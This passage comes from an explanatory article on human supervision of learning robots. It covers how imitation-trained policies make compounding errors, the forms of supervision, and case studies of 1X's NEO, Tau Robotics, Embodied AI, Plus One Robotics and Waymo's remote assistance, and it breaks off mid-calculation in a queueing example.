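# Human supervision of learning robots in early deployment: who supervises, and for how long

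## How learning robots make mistakes and what supervisors do

A learning robot is a physical machine whose behaviour comes largely from training on data, and may change with further training after it is deployed. Companies are putting such robots into homes, factories and streets before they work reliably. A supervisor is anyone who watches a robot while it works, helps it or stands by to stop it, whether from the same room or from a screen in another city. Driverless cars are also learning robots, and are the best documented case of companies removing the supervisor.

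A household robot loading a dishwasher in a kitchen it has never seen may face a crooked stack of plates, an unfamiliar rack and a wine glass near the edge of the counter. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a post by the American humanoid robot maker Figure, says the chore is difficult because the robot must separate stacked dishes, turn them over or pass them from hand to hand, and fit them into a rack with a tolerance of about a centimetre, and because no two loads are alike. Figure has since released a video of its Helix 02 system unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, through 61 consecutive actions without human help. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) dates the video to 27 January. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Figure released no data on error rates with it. Two weeks later, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and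 Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, put kitchen cleaning in its second-lowest category, "significant limits in lab". No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen from start to finish, and Figure had not shown its dishwasher routine in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### How a robot learns a task

The part of the robot that learns is its policy, a program trained to turn what the robot senses into its next action. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that the company Physical Intelligence built for two-armed robots on wheels. It takes in camera images, joint positions and a written instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink". It first produces a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the plate". It then produces target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and target speeds for the base, at 50 commands a second. Simple motor controllers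 follow those targets. No separate software plans the path or checks for collisions, so whether an arm stops short of a wine glass or somebody's hand depends on what the policy has learned.

Most such policies start from imitation learning. Operators steer the robot through the task many times while a computer records what the robot senses and what the operator makes it do. In the standard method, behaviour cloning, engineers then adjust the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in roughly 100 homes. That is not much for such a varied job, and 97.6 percent of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and captioned web images.

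Reinforcement learning works from results instead of examples. The robot tries actions, a reward function scores the outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık) uses the dishwasher to explain why this is awkward in a home. The robot would need many attempts with real dishes, and somebody would have to write a reward function that captures everything the household means by a well-loaded machine. Developers increasingly mix the two kinds of data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model that still learns by imitation, but from data that includes failed attempts and runs by robots trained with reinforcement learning, with labels that distinguish good episodes from bad ones.

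How well a policy works depends on the situations its training covered. It can fail when the data it meets in use differ from the data it met in training, a mismatch that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls covariate shift. The mismatch is small in a laboratory, where the counter, plates and lighting stay the same from day to day. It is larger in a home, where people buy new pans, move the furniture, and walk through the robot's workspace or reach across it. The mismatch matters less for driving around a room than for handling objects because, as Rivière and Denain observe, a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass.

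More varied training helps. Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes absent from their training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes themselves. In three real homes, the full model consistently made progress on chores such as putting dishes in the sink, which is easier than racking them. However, it failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe.

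Rivière and Denain suspect that a robot copes more easily with a new location than with familiar objects in a new state, such as a nearly full dishwasher or plates with dried food on them, and they found that nobody had tested those variations. Ai and colleagues have since reported that π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. These tests, which the developer ran on its own model, are good evidence that robots can work in a growing range of homes, but much weaker evidence of how often something goes wrong during a month in one of them.

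### Why small slips grow

When a robot loads a dishwasher, each decision changes what its cameras show next. If the gripper closes on a plate slightly off centre, the plate may tilt. The demonstrators were good at the job and never held a plate that way, so the recordings contain no example of how to continue. The policy's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong than its last, and a wrong action puts the robot in a situation even less like the recordings. Roboticists call this compounding error. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, uses the same example of a misaligned grasp and concludes that a policy can match the recorded demonstrations closely and still fail once it runs on its own.

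Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast the damage can grow, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set their result beside a better one. Let a task last T steps, and let each step cost something between 0 (a good step) and 1 (a bad one). Write J for the expected total cost of a run. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. A policy that learned only from recorded demonstrations then satisfies

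J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

The bound grows with the square of T because the policy has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and in the worst case a single mistake spoils every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these gives εT². Ross and colleagues stress that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the length.

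Their remedy brings the expert back. The policy runs, the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, engineers add those answers to the data and retrain, and the cycle repeats. For a policy that reaches error rate ε in the situations it gets into by itself, the bound becomes

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uεT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to εT. If nobody can recover, because the plate has slid behind the machine, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The two bounds also measure ε in different situations, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is easier to achieve on tidy demonstrations than among tilted plates.

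Suppose ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000. A robot that receives 50 commands a second completes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds, though a model that issues its commands in batches makes fewer separate decisions. With interactive training and u close to 1, the bound allows 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 bad step more than the expert. Without interactive training, it allows 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 bad steps, which is the whole run, so the guarantee rules out nothing. A robot that never recovers from its first slip would have a 63 percent chance of slipping during the run, and on average about 368 of its 1,000 steps would be bad. That is fewer than the bound allows, but still several hundred times the one bad step allowed with interactive training at the same nominal error rate.

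It is unclear how close real robots come to the worst case. Many current policies commit to a burst of actions before they use the cameras again. Longer bursts often work better, and one explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors that compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested this explanation by reducing compounding error in several ways, including human corrections, and checking whether short bursts then caught up with long ones. The gap narrowed only modestly. It mattered more whether the demonstrators' actions had depended on earlier events, a dependence that a policy cannot copy from the current view alone. Compounding error did play a significant role with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. A robot trained on far more data may be in a similar position in an unfamiliar kitchen if little of that data resembles the kitchen.

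### Task failure and harmful mistakes

The bounds count bad steps regardless of their consequences, but supervision must distinguish task failures from harmful mistakes. A task failure means the robot does not complete its job, whether or not it harms anything. A harmful mistake is an action that injures someone or damages property, or would have done so if nobody had intervened.

Task failures and harmful mistakes can occur separately. Black and colleagues report that their robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting items away. If it never gets the items in, it has failed the task, but the only loss is time. Another robot might load every dish, add detergent and start the dishwasher, but knock a wine glass off the counter and break it along the way. It has completed the task but made a harmful mistake. The mistake still counts as harmful if a supervisor catches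 the arm in time to prevent the breakage.

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. Most people would step in if the jar is glass, but they might let the robot carry on if it is plastic. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, summarises the same work using a drinking glass, which is worth an intervention when full and less so when empty. The robot's movement can be identical in all these cases, but the consequences of a mistake differ. Plain behaviour cloning ignores those consequences, so in training a deviation that causes a spill gets no more weight than an equally improbable one that does no harm.

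Success rates are therefore a poor measure of safety. Black and colleagues score a run roughly by the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earns about 50 percent, but readers can't tell from that score alone whether a dish cracked. The harm a mistake causes also depends on the robot's surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks warehouse items, works in a zone without people, so when it drops a box, only the box is lost. Dropping a box beside a toddler could injure the child.

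### What the supervisor is there to do

A supervisor has three jobs: finishing work that the robot cannot do, preventing harm, and supplying training data. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system, Sirius, in which one person does all of them. The operator watches the robot handle objects, takes the controls when it is failing or about to fail, and carries it through the difficult part. The system stores the episode for the next round of training. Formally, the team's action at each step is

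I × (the person's action) + (1 − I) × (the policy's action)

where I is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues want a policy that does better alone and a lower average I, which is the intervention rate counted in steps. Monitoring time, the time the person must spend watching, does not appear in the formula. An operator who touches the controls once an hour has an intervention rate near zero and has still given up the hour.

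An unreliable robot is still useful to a customer if the work gets finished. Loki Robotics says it has run cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices. According to Rivière and Denain, the company has said publicly that many unusual cases needed a person at the controls. In this kind of work, the supervisor can wait until the robot is clearly stuck.

Preventing harm leaves no such margin, because the supervisor has to act on a prediction. Korkmaz and Bıyık turn this into a formula. The person compares the value Q of what they would do themselves with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and takes over with probability

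Φ(Q(own action) − Q(expected robot action) − c)

Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and c is the effort of intervening. A person who trusts the robot too much expects a better action than the one it is about to take, and so does not intervene. If the controls are awkward to reach, c goes up and the person lets more mistakes through. The formula is only a model of supervisors, and it assumes a noisy expert, but it shows where prevention can fail.

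Supervisors also produce training data, which is the part of their job that customers are least likely to notice. Their corrections show the policy what to do in situations the original demonstrators never entered, and spoken instructions can also be used for training. Black and colleagues had people talk their wheeled robots through chores one step at a time. These sessions made up only about 11 percent of the examples from which the robots learned to choose their next step, but performance dropped significantly when the team left the sessions out.

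Preventing damage can conflict with teaching the robot. The better error bound from Ross and colleagues depends on expert answers for the situations the robot itself creates. A cautious supervisor who takes over at the first sign of a mistake prevents breakages but also keeps the robot out of situations it needs to learn to recover from.

### Forms of supervision

In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance, and the policy contributes nothing. Developers use it to record demonstrations and to rescue robots that are stuck. Each robot needs its own operator, and onlookers may be unable to tell teleoperation from autonomy. Rivière and Denain judged that 1X's home robot, Neo, did not appear to be working by itself in a video of it watering plants.

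Under continuous monitoring with takeover, also known as human-gated control, the policy controls the robot until the supervisor decides to take over. Liu and colleagues chose this method for Sirius because they wanted assurance that the task would succeed without relying on the robot to detect its own problems. The method requires a person's uninterrupted attention.

In remote assistance on request, the robot, or software that monitors it, calls a person, who answers a question or gives advice while the robot keeps control of its movements. This is called robot-gated control because the machine decides when to involve a person. Vulcan calls for help in the rare cases where it cannot handle an item, though someone may then take over or fetch the item by hand. When the policy handles the movements, a person may need to contribute very little. Ai and colleagues describe voice coaching at Physical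 Intelligence in which a person talked π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer with a series of short instructions. One person could in principle assist many robots if each robot can detect when it needs help.

Supervisors who review a robot's work afterwards have no contact with it while it works. For π0.7, people watched recorded episodes, scored their quality from 1 to 5 and marked the segments in which the robot had made a mistake, such as missing a grasp or doing the wrong step. The labels let engineers train on bad runs without teaching the robot to repeat them. A reviewer can improve the next version of the policy and find a harmful mistake that everyone missed, but too late to prevent the damage it caused.

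An operator can combine these forms and shift to less demanding ones as a robot improves. Views differ on how far this shift should go. One view holds that people should stay with the robot until its mistakes are rare and then leave. Another holds that people should remain on call permanently, because a deployed robot will always meet situations its training did not prepare it for. A third holds that neither the robot's safety nor the proof of it should depend on a person watching.

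## The case for staying with the robot until mistakes are rare

People who want supervision to end once mistakes are rare treat supervision as a stage of training. A company sends the robot out while still unreliable, keeps a person with it, trains the policy on what happens, and withdraws the person when they have little left to do. Robotaxi companies did this with the safety monitors in their cars, and some makers of home and factory robots now plan to do the same.

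### Why the robot should learn on the job

The argument starts with a shortage of training data. A laboratory kitchen contains only what the researchers thought to put in it, while real kitchens differ from one another and change from week to week. Tests by Black and colleagues showed that this variety improves a policy, and simulation cannot yet supply it. *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, published by PYMNTS, reports that simulated environments still model the physics of grasping real objects poorly. It also cites an estimate by Ali Ansari, chief executive of the data company Micro1, that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data.

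A paid service could collect such data much faster than a research team. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company that hires out humanoid cleaning robots, plans to do 1,000 cleanings a week in the city by 2027, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. It usually sends two robots, so one-hour visits would produce 2,000 hours of recordings a week, compared with the total of about 400 hours that Black and colleagues had from their wheeled robots. Much of Tau's footage would show a robot vacuuming an ordinary floor, which soon stops being informative, but it would also include rare and awkward situations.

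An unreliable robot can work in homes and factories only if someone makes up for its failings. Alone, it would leave jobs half done and might hurt someone. With an operator, the job gets finished and the robot can attempt tasks it does not yet do well. Foundation, which makes humanoid robots for factories, says it works this way. Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy* describes the robot running by itself most of the time while a remote person steps in on unusual cases, which keeps the production line moving and turns each failure into labelled training data.

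Those corrections should then improve the policy. The interactive training that Ross and colleagues analysed needs a policy that makes mistakes and an expert who shows how to recover from them, and a supervised workplace has both. But if an operator steers the robot through an entire task, the recording is just another expert demonstration, with few of the mistakes, such as tilted plates, that the robot would have made by itself. A company that teleoperates everything collects data from a variety of real homes, but it still has to let the robot fail before it can record recoveries from the policy's own mistakes.

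Finally, supervised work is supposed to train the robot until it no longer needs supervision. Suppose a task takes 10,000 supervised hours to learn. One robot working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to work as many hours unsupervised, but a thousand robots running the same policy would need only ten hours each. Customers also pay for the supervised hours, so the company does not have to finance all the training in advance.

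However, a falling intervention rate saves no wages until the operator can supervise several robots or leave, because monitoring takes just as long when interventions are rarer. The argument holds only if the rate falls a long way with training, and how far it falls has to be measured.

### 1X's NEO and its experts

The robot company 1X opened orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home, on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. In what 1X calls Expert Mode, the owner could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through a chore it did not know, and NEO would learn from the session.

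The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that the expert is a 1X employee in the United States who teleoperates the robot, wearing a virtual-reality headset and seeing through two wide-angle cameras in its head. The owner books a time, then admits the expert by voice command or on a phone. Rings at the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a headset and the app. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that owners can end a scheduled task at any time.

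Experts connect only by appointment, so none is watching when NEO works alone. It is then up to the owner, if at home, to keep the risk of early use tolerable. 1X also reduces the danger by giving NEO a light, padded body and, according to SMARTmania, blocking all cooking at first.

NEO can do little without an expert. BGR suggests that it probably can't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. In an early press trial described by SMARTmania, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was steering it throughout, so some of its limits lie in the body or the controls, and better training of the policy may not remove them.

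1X promises that owners will need experts less and less, and in January 2026 it presented a model meant to handle the tasks that had required one. The model generates a short video of how the task should look and converts it into movements. It learned largely from internet video. If such video can teach a robot to handle objects that nobody has demonstrated to it, as 1X claims, there is less reason to collect data in customers' homes. But the model is still limited. SMARTmania reports that it had trouble with pouring and needed 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement.

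Customers were still waiting for NEO in late 2026. On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full production. The first robots were going to its laboratory and to internal home testing. The company said buyers had reserved its entire first-year capacity of more than 10,000 robots within five days, though SMARTmania notes that a reservation required only a refundable $200 deposit. As of November, the site expected some American customers to receive a robot by the end of the year, others later, and customers abroad no earlier than 2027.

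### Tau's operators in San Francisco

Tau sells cleaning visits instead of robots, and a remote operator attends every visit. It opened the service to the public in late July 2026 at $30 an hour, as a pilot for up to 1,000 invited households. It then had eight humanoids, most of them used for development, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. The operators wear virtual-reality goggles and see through the robot's cameras. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that the operator decides when to let the robot do a task on its own and when to steer it, which is human-gated control. Harder jobs, such as making a bed or folding laundry, use full teleoperation, in which the operator performs the motions and the robot copies them.

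If something goes wrong, the operator can put the robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down. This is a sensible way to stop a humanoid, because cutting the power while it is standing could make it fall. The safety mode cannot help once the robot has started to fall. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that these machines are heavier than they look and may thrash and hit somebody as they try to get up. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, said operators also watch to make sure people and robots do not get too close.

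Tau also relies on the household. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) found that the company's terms require an adult to stay at home for the whole visit, and that anyone present can stop it. If someone does, the customer loses the fee unless Tau chooses to refund it. The microphones are off, so the operator would not hear a shouted warning, and only someone in the room could respond to it.

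Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises two visits to a reporter who booked the service without at first identifying as a journalist. On the first visit, the robot had trouble with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Cornelia Weinzierl, Tau's co-founder, said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The first visit exposes a weakness in relying on a person to make early deployment tolerable, because the connection to that person can fail too.

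Koch estimates that Tau will phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029. That is unusually definite, given that he told CBS News the company is "not entirely sure" where the robot's limits are. He said in the same interview that the robot did not know where to vacuum and that mostly humans directed it. By November, Weinzierl was saying that it could vacuum and mop without human help. The policy may have improved in between, or she may have meant that the robot can vacuum once a person has chosen the place. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that the available reporting does not establish how much of a job the robot does alone or how often operators intervene.

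Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November. If it reaches 1,000 a week, with two robots on each one-hour visit and each robot still needing its own operator, it will need 2,000 operator hours a week, or 50 people working full time. Tau would then have a strong reason to withdraw the operators on schedule, whether or not the robots are ready.

### A month with an operator at Embodied AI

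Factories are easier places to learn because the same job repeats all day. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company that grew out of the technical university EPFL, announced a wheeled humanoid called AIR on 6 November. According to the company, a human operator controls AIR at the start of every job, so it does useful work from its first shift. The company records each run and trains AIR on the recordings until it can do the task itself, "typically within a month". Other robots can then use what AIR has learned. The operator stays available to help with anything AIR has not seen before.

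Embodied AI promises to end continuous control within weeks but does not mention the operator leaving. In practice, its plan is closer than Tau's to permanent on-call support. The one-month timeline is also the company's own claim about a new product, AIR, which manufacturers are still testing. The announcement does not report how long particular tasks took.

The company does report one reliability figure, 98 percent against a customer's goal of 90 percent. It comes from Embodied AI's own data on an earlier two-armed factory machine that handled cables, so it doesn't show how reliable AIR is. At 98 percent, 10 of every 500 operations would fail, where the customer would have accepted 50. At one operation a minute, these would take a little over eight hours, and somebody would have to deal with a failure about every 50 minutes.

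A 98 percent success rate is probably good enough to let one operator cover several machines, if each failure only leaves a cable out of its socket until a person fixes it. If one failure in ten damaged the product or struck a worker, the same rate would mean a harmful mistake every shift. Embodied AI does not separate the two kinds of failure. It also does not state how many operations the customer tested, so the true rate could be noticeably better or worse.

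### Whether the wait is three years or ten

Goldberg thinks the timetables for homes are far too short. He told CBS News that the science needs about another decade before humanoids can do household work such as cleaning effectively. According to Maxam, he told ABC that sweeping, wiping counters and cleaning under things are very hard for a robot, and that even lifting objects from the floor still causes trouble. Goldberg also distrusts the companies' videos, because viewers cannot tell whether somebody sped up the film, steered the robot or arranged the room so that the robot would succeed that one time.

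Tau's founders respond by pointing to what their robots can already do. Koch told ABC that vacuuming works "pretty well already" and that wiping a kitchen counter is "pretty doable". Weinzierl says the model improves as the company collects more data, as Reuters reported and Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* relays in Greek. Early in its training, for example, the robot tended to miss the floor behind and under tables and chairs. One customer found it fairly good at spraying and wiping a surface but less effective on a bathtub.

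These reports count against Goldberg's remark that he would be surprised if the robots came close to doing a useful job of cleaning. They are much weaker evidence against his ten-year timeline, because a person supervised every visit. Independent assessments are closer to his view. Rivière and Denain gave kitchen cleaning a low rating in their survey for Epoch AI, and Zornitsa Todorova, an analyst at Barclays, told CBS News that meaningful adoption of humanoids will take at least five years.

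The case for temporary supervision ties withdrawal to the robot's record, so it holds even if the wait is long. But a longer wait makes supervision more expensive. At Tau's planned volume, one operator per robot comes to about 104,000 operator hours a year. Waiting until 2036 instead of 2029 would add more than 700,000 hours, even if the service never grew beyond San Francisco. Vacuuming and mopping may well reach the standard years before bed-making does. A company could then withdraw supervision one task at a time, which is easier to defend than a single date for the whole robot.

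### Strangers behind the cameras

The cameras that let the operator see and the policy learn also let strangers see inside the home. Tau's robots film continuously from the head and both wrists, and customers cannot decline the recording. KTVU quotes the company as saying that its models learn from the footage, "including unblurred faces". Tau does not run facial recognition on it. The robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and customers can put other rooms or objects off limits. Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer requests deletion, and it admits that it cannot "un-train" a model that has already used a recording. The Gadgeteer notes that Tau's licence to the footage is perpetual and continues after a customer closes their account.

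1X offers more protection. It says it can blur people so the expert does not see them, and owners can mark areas where the expert cannot send the robot. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports that no expert can take control without the owner's approval. Owners can also stop 1X from using their data to improve the robot. But Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, described sharing it as a "social contract" with buyers and told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

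Each protection either leaves some private information exposed or limits what the robot can do. Blurring a face leaves the letters on the table legible, as SMARTmania notes. A robot that may not enter the bathroom cannot clean it or learn to clean it. If many owners closed off rooms and refused to share data, there would be much less reason to put unfinished robots in homes.

Consent also protects people less than it seems to. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba robot vacuum photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela, hired to label the pictures, shared some of them, including one of a woman on a toilet, in closed social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, and the labelling company both called this a breach of contract. In MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023),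 testers said they had agreed to help train a machine and had not expected strangers to pass the pictures around. A home robot also records guests and children, who may not have agreed to anything.

Defenders answer that households already admit cleaners, plumbers and electricians. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the driverless car company Cruise and now runs a home robot company, has pointed to Airbnb and Uber as services that people adopted despite privacy concerns. The comparison with a cleaner is fair for the live view, since an operator watching for an hour sees roughly what a cleaner would. It fails for the recording, because a cleaner does not normally film the visit and keep a permanent licence to the footage. Withdrawing the operator would end the live view, but the old footage would remain, and an autonomous robot would still need its cameras.

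### Remote labour sold as autonomy

Some critics object mainly to how companies present the operators. Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, complained of a gap between what NEO can do today and what 1X promises as it takes customers' money. The Jerusalem Post reports that he counted only two fully autonomous tasks in the demonstrations: opening a door for guests and taking away a plastic cup. Jang and colleagues mentioned the operators in one sentence of the launch announcement, after describing a robot that folds laundry, organises shelves and lets the owner "come back to a cleaner space every day".

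Crowe (2025), the executive editor of a robotics trade publication, argues in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* that 1X should sell NEO as a platform for remote work. He says this would bring in revenue long before autonomy is ready and provide a route towards it, but the company would have to be open about when a person is in control. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, has a similar concern about robots in general, since people may not know whether they are dealing with a remote operator or the robot's own software. NEO's coloured ear rings show which is in control, provided people know what the colours mean.

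Tau is blunter. It states in its terms that "A person is controlling it", and Koch says openly that the robot cannot do everything by itself. Tau's customers also risk less, because they pay for an hour of cleaning and get it, well or badly done, even if the robot never learns to work alone. Somebody who pays $20,000 for NEO is also relying on a forecast that the experts will become unnecessary, and bears the loss if the forecast is wrong. Before ordering, that buyer most needs to know which chores NEO completes without an expert and how often it fails at them, which a light on the robot cannot show.

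## The case for keeping people on call permanently

Embodied AI plans to keep its operators available even after they give up continuous control. Supporters of the second view of supervision would make that arrangement permanent. They expect robots to always need some help, and they want that help to be so quick, and one helper to serve so many robots, that the remaining failures matter very little.

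### Why unusual situations do not run out

Developers soon have plenty of data on the situations a robot meets often, but a great many rare ones remain. Suppose there are 5,000 kinds of awkward situation and a robot meets each kind once in 10,000 working hours on average. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year will probably not meet a given kind in its first year, but it will meet an awkward situation of some kind every two hours on average. Teaching it to handle one kind would eliminate only one in 5,000 of these problems.

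Large fleets weaken this argument. A thousand such robots would together meet each kind of situation about 200 times a year, which may be enough to learn from. Human help stays necessary only if new kinds keep appearing, as they seem to on the roads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, keep meeting new situations they have no set response for as the company expands across 15 American cities.

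Even a robot that never leaves its warehouse faces changing conditions, according to Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation*. Manufacturers change the shape and colour of their boxes, and shipping companies change their labels, without telling the robot's maker. Packages get bigger and more colourful before the end-of-year holidays. The company's robots have also met loose rubbish from burst packaging and long strips of paper tangled around parcels. Parts wear out too. A failing suction cup makes a robot miss items it used to pick, and a person may spot the cause long before the software can.

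The argument shows only that requests will never fall to zero. A robot that got stuck once a year could stop and wait for its owner. Keeping somebody on call around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or more than four full-time workers, even if requests are rare. Permanent help therefore makes sense for a large fleet, or for robots whose unanswered failures are expensive.

### Warehouse picking at Plus One Robotics

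Plus One was an early commercial advocate of permanent remote help for robots. It sells robots that sort parcels and unload pallets, along with the remote help. Three of its engineers, Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, argued in a short paper from about 2022, *Robots Work, People Rule*, that warehouse automation must have human supervision in its core design to be commercially viable.

In this system, software detects a failed pick and sends a request to a waiting worker, the "crew chief", who may be serving many robots. The crew chief views the robot's image and clicks on the item the robot should pick. The robot tries that item, and the system stores the request and the answer for later training. The exchange takes 5 to 6 seconds, whereas a worker who has to walk to the robot may need minutes.

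Suay and colleagues tested this for 15 weeks on a working production line. They started with a vision model trained on about 9,000 images, and about 23,000 of 36,000 pick cycles, nearly two thirds, needed a person's help. Retraining on the crew chiefs' answers raised the model's average precision, a score for how accurately it finds objects, from 0.58 to 0.82 on the new items. The retrained model still scored higher on the original test images, at about 0.95. Meanwhile, the customer's parcels kept moving, which is the purpose of keeping people on call.

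Later figures from Plus One Robotics are much lower. Across 60 robots at five customers, people intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks in 2023, or about 1.5 percent. The company doesn't say how much of the difference comes from learning and how much from easier parcels or better hardware. Even at the lower rate, each robot needed help about 170 times a day, far too many for someone to walk over each time. The work is manageable remotely, because at ten seconds each, the longest stop the company quotes, the interventions would take about 10,600 hours, a year's work for five or six people.

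The cost claims are harder to accept. Plus One calculates that 300,000 interventions in one warehouse would cost $15 million with local staff ($50 each) and $750,000 with remote staff ($2.50 each). At those rates, remote staff should have saved the five customers about $180 million on the 3.8 million interventions in 2023. The company puts the saving at nearly $5 million and does not explain the difference. Since Plus One sells the service, customers have reason to work out their own figures.

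Plus One also answers critics who call the helper a crutch for weak machine learning. It says some items are so rare that no model could learn them in time to meet a customer's requirements. A robot that learned continuously from its own attempts would make many mistakes, which would be unacceptable in a warehouse. There is also always a lag between the first appearance of a new package and the first model that can handle it. These are good reasons to have help during the lag, but they do not show that the lag will always be long enough to justify paying for a crew chief.

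Warehouse picking is also an unusually favourable case. The arm can stop and wait without endangering anyone, and it can usually detect that its gripper is empty. Remote workers correct more than 98 percent of the problems, according to Plus One, and warehouse staff can deal with the rest. In a home, only the owner is there to do that.

### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Unlike a picking arm, a car in traffic cannot always stop and wait, so Waymo designed its remote assistance to let the car keep driving itself. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026.

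The software in a Waymo car starts every request, and agents do not watch the cars for signs of trouble. The software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when the car could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has trained and certified for that type of question, and the agent gets the tools needed to answer it. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean or whether anyone is in it. Others ask for a path around an obstacle, so agents must at times see the road as well as the interior. Agents at Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car does and see its planned next move, while those at Motional get only the exterior views.

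The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent replies. If advice arrives, the software compares it with current conditions and may use it, delay it or reject it. McNamara points to a recorded case in which an agent suggested a path and the car held back because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a shared pool to take the next request from any car.

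A car can most reliably reject a remote agent's instruction when the agent proposes a bad path, because its sensors can detect that something is in the way. It is less able to reject a wrong answer about something it could not work out for itself. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after acting on an agent's wrong answer.

Waymo has a separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, for problems that a quick answer cannot resolve. Its members respond to collisions, talk to riders and police, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained member can go beyond advice and prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this ability only in training.

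### How many robots one person can serve

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on the day of the letter, reports that about 70 agents, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The ratio for cars on the road is lower, because some of the fleet is always charging, being cleaned or parked. At a hearing in San Francisco two weeks later, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet. The company has grown since then.

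The February figures also put an upper bound on how much help the cars could have been getting. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week. Even without pauses, the agents could have spent an average of only 1.8 minutes on each ride. That is too little time to drive a car across a city remotely, so the figures support Waymo's claim that people advise the cars instead of driving them. The cars could still have asked for help rarely, or several times per ride if each request was short.

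How many robots one person can serve depends on how often they ask and how long an answer takes. Take a hypothetical fleet of 20 robots, each of which asks for help twice an hour, with a single agent who needs one minute per answer on average. The agent receives 40 requests an hour and could answer 60, and is therefore busy 40/60, or 67 percent, of the time. That seems comfortable, but requests do not arrive at even intervals. In the simplest queueing model, in which both arrivals and answer times vary at random, the average wait before an answer begins is

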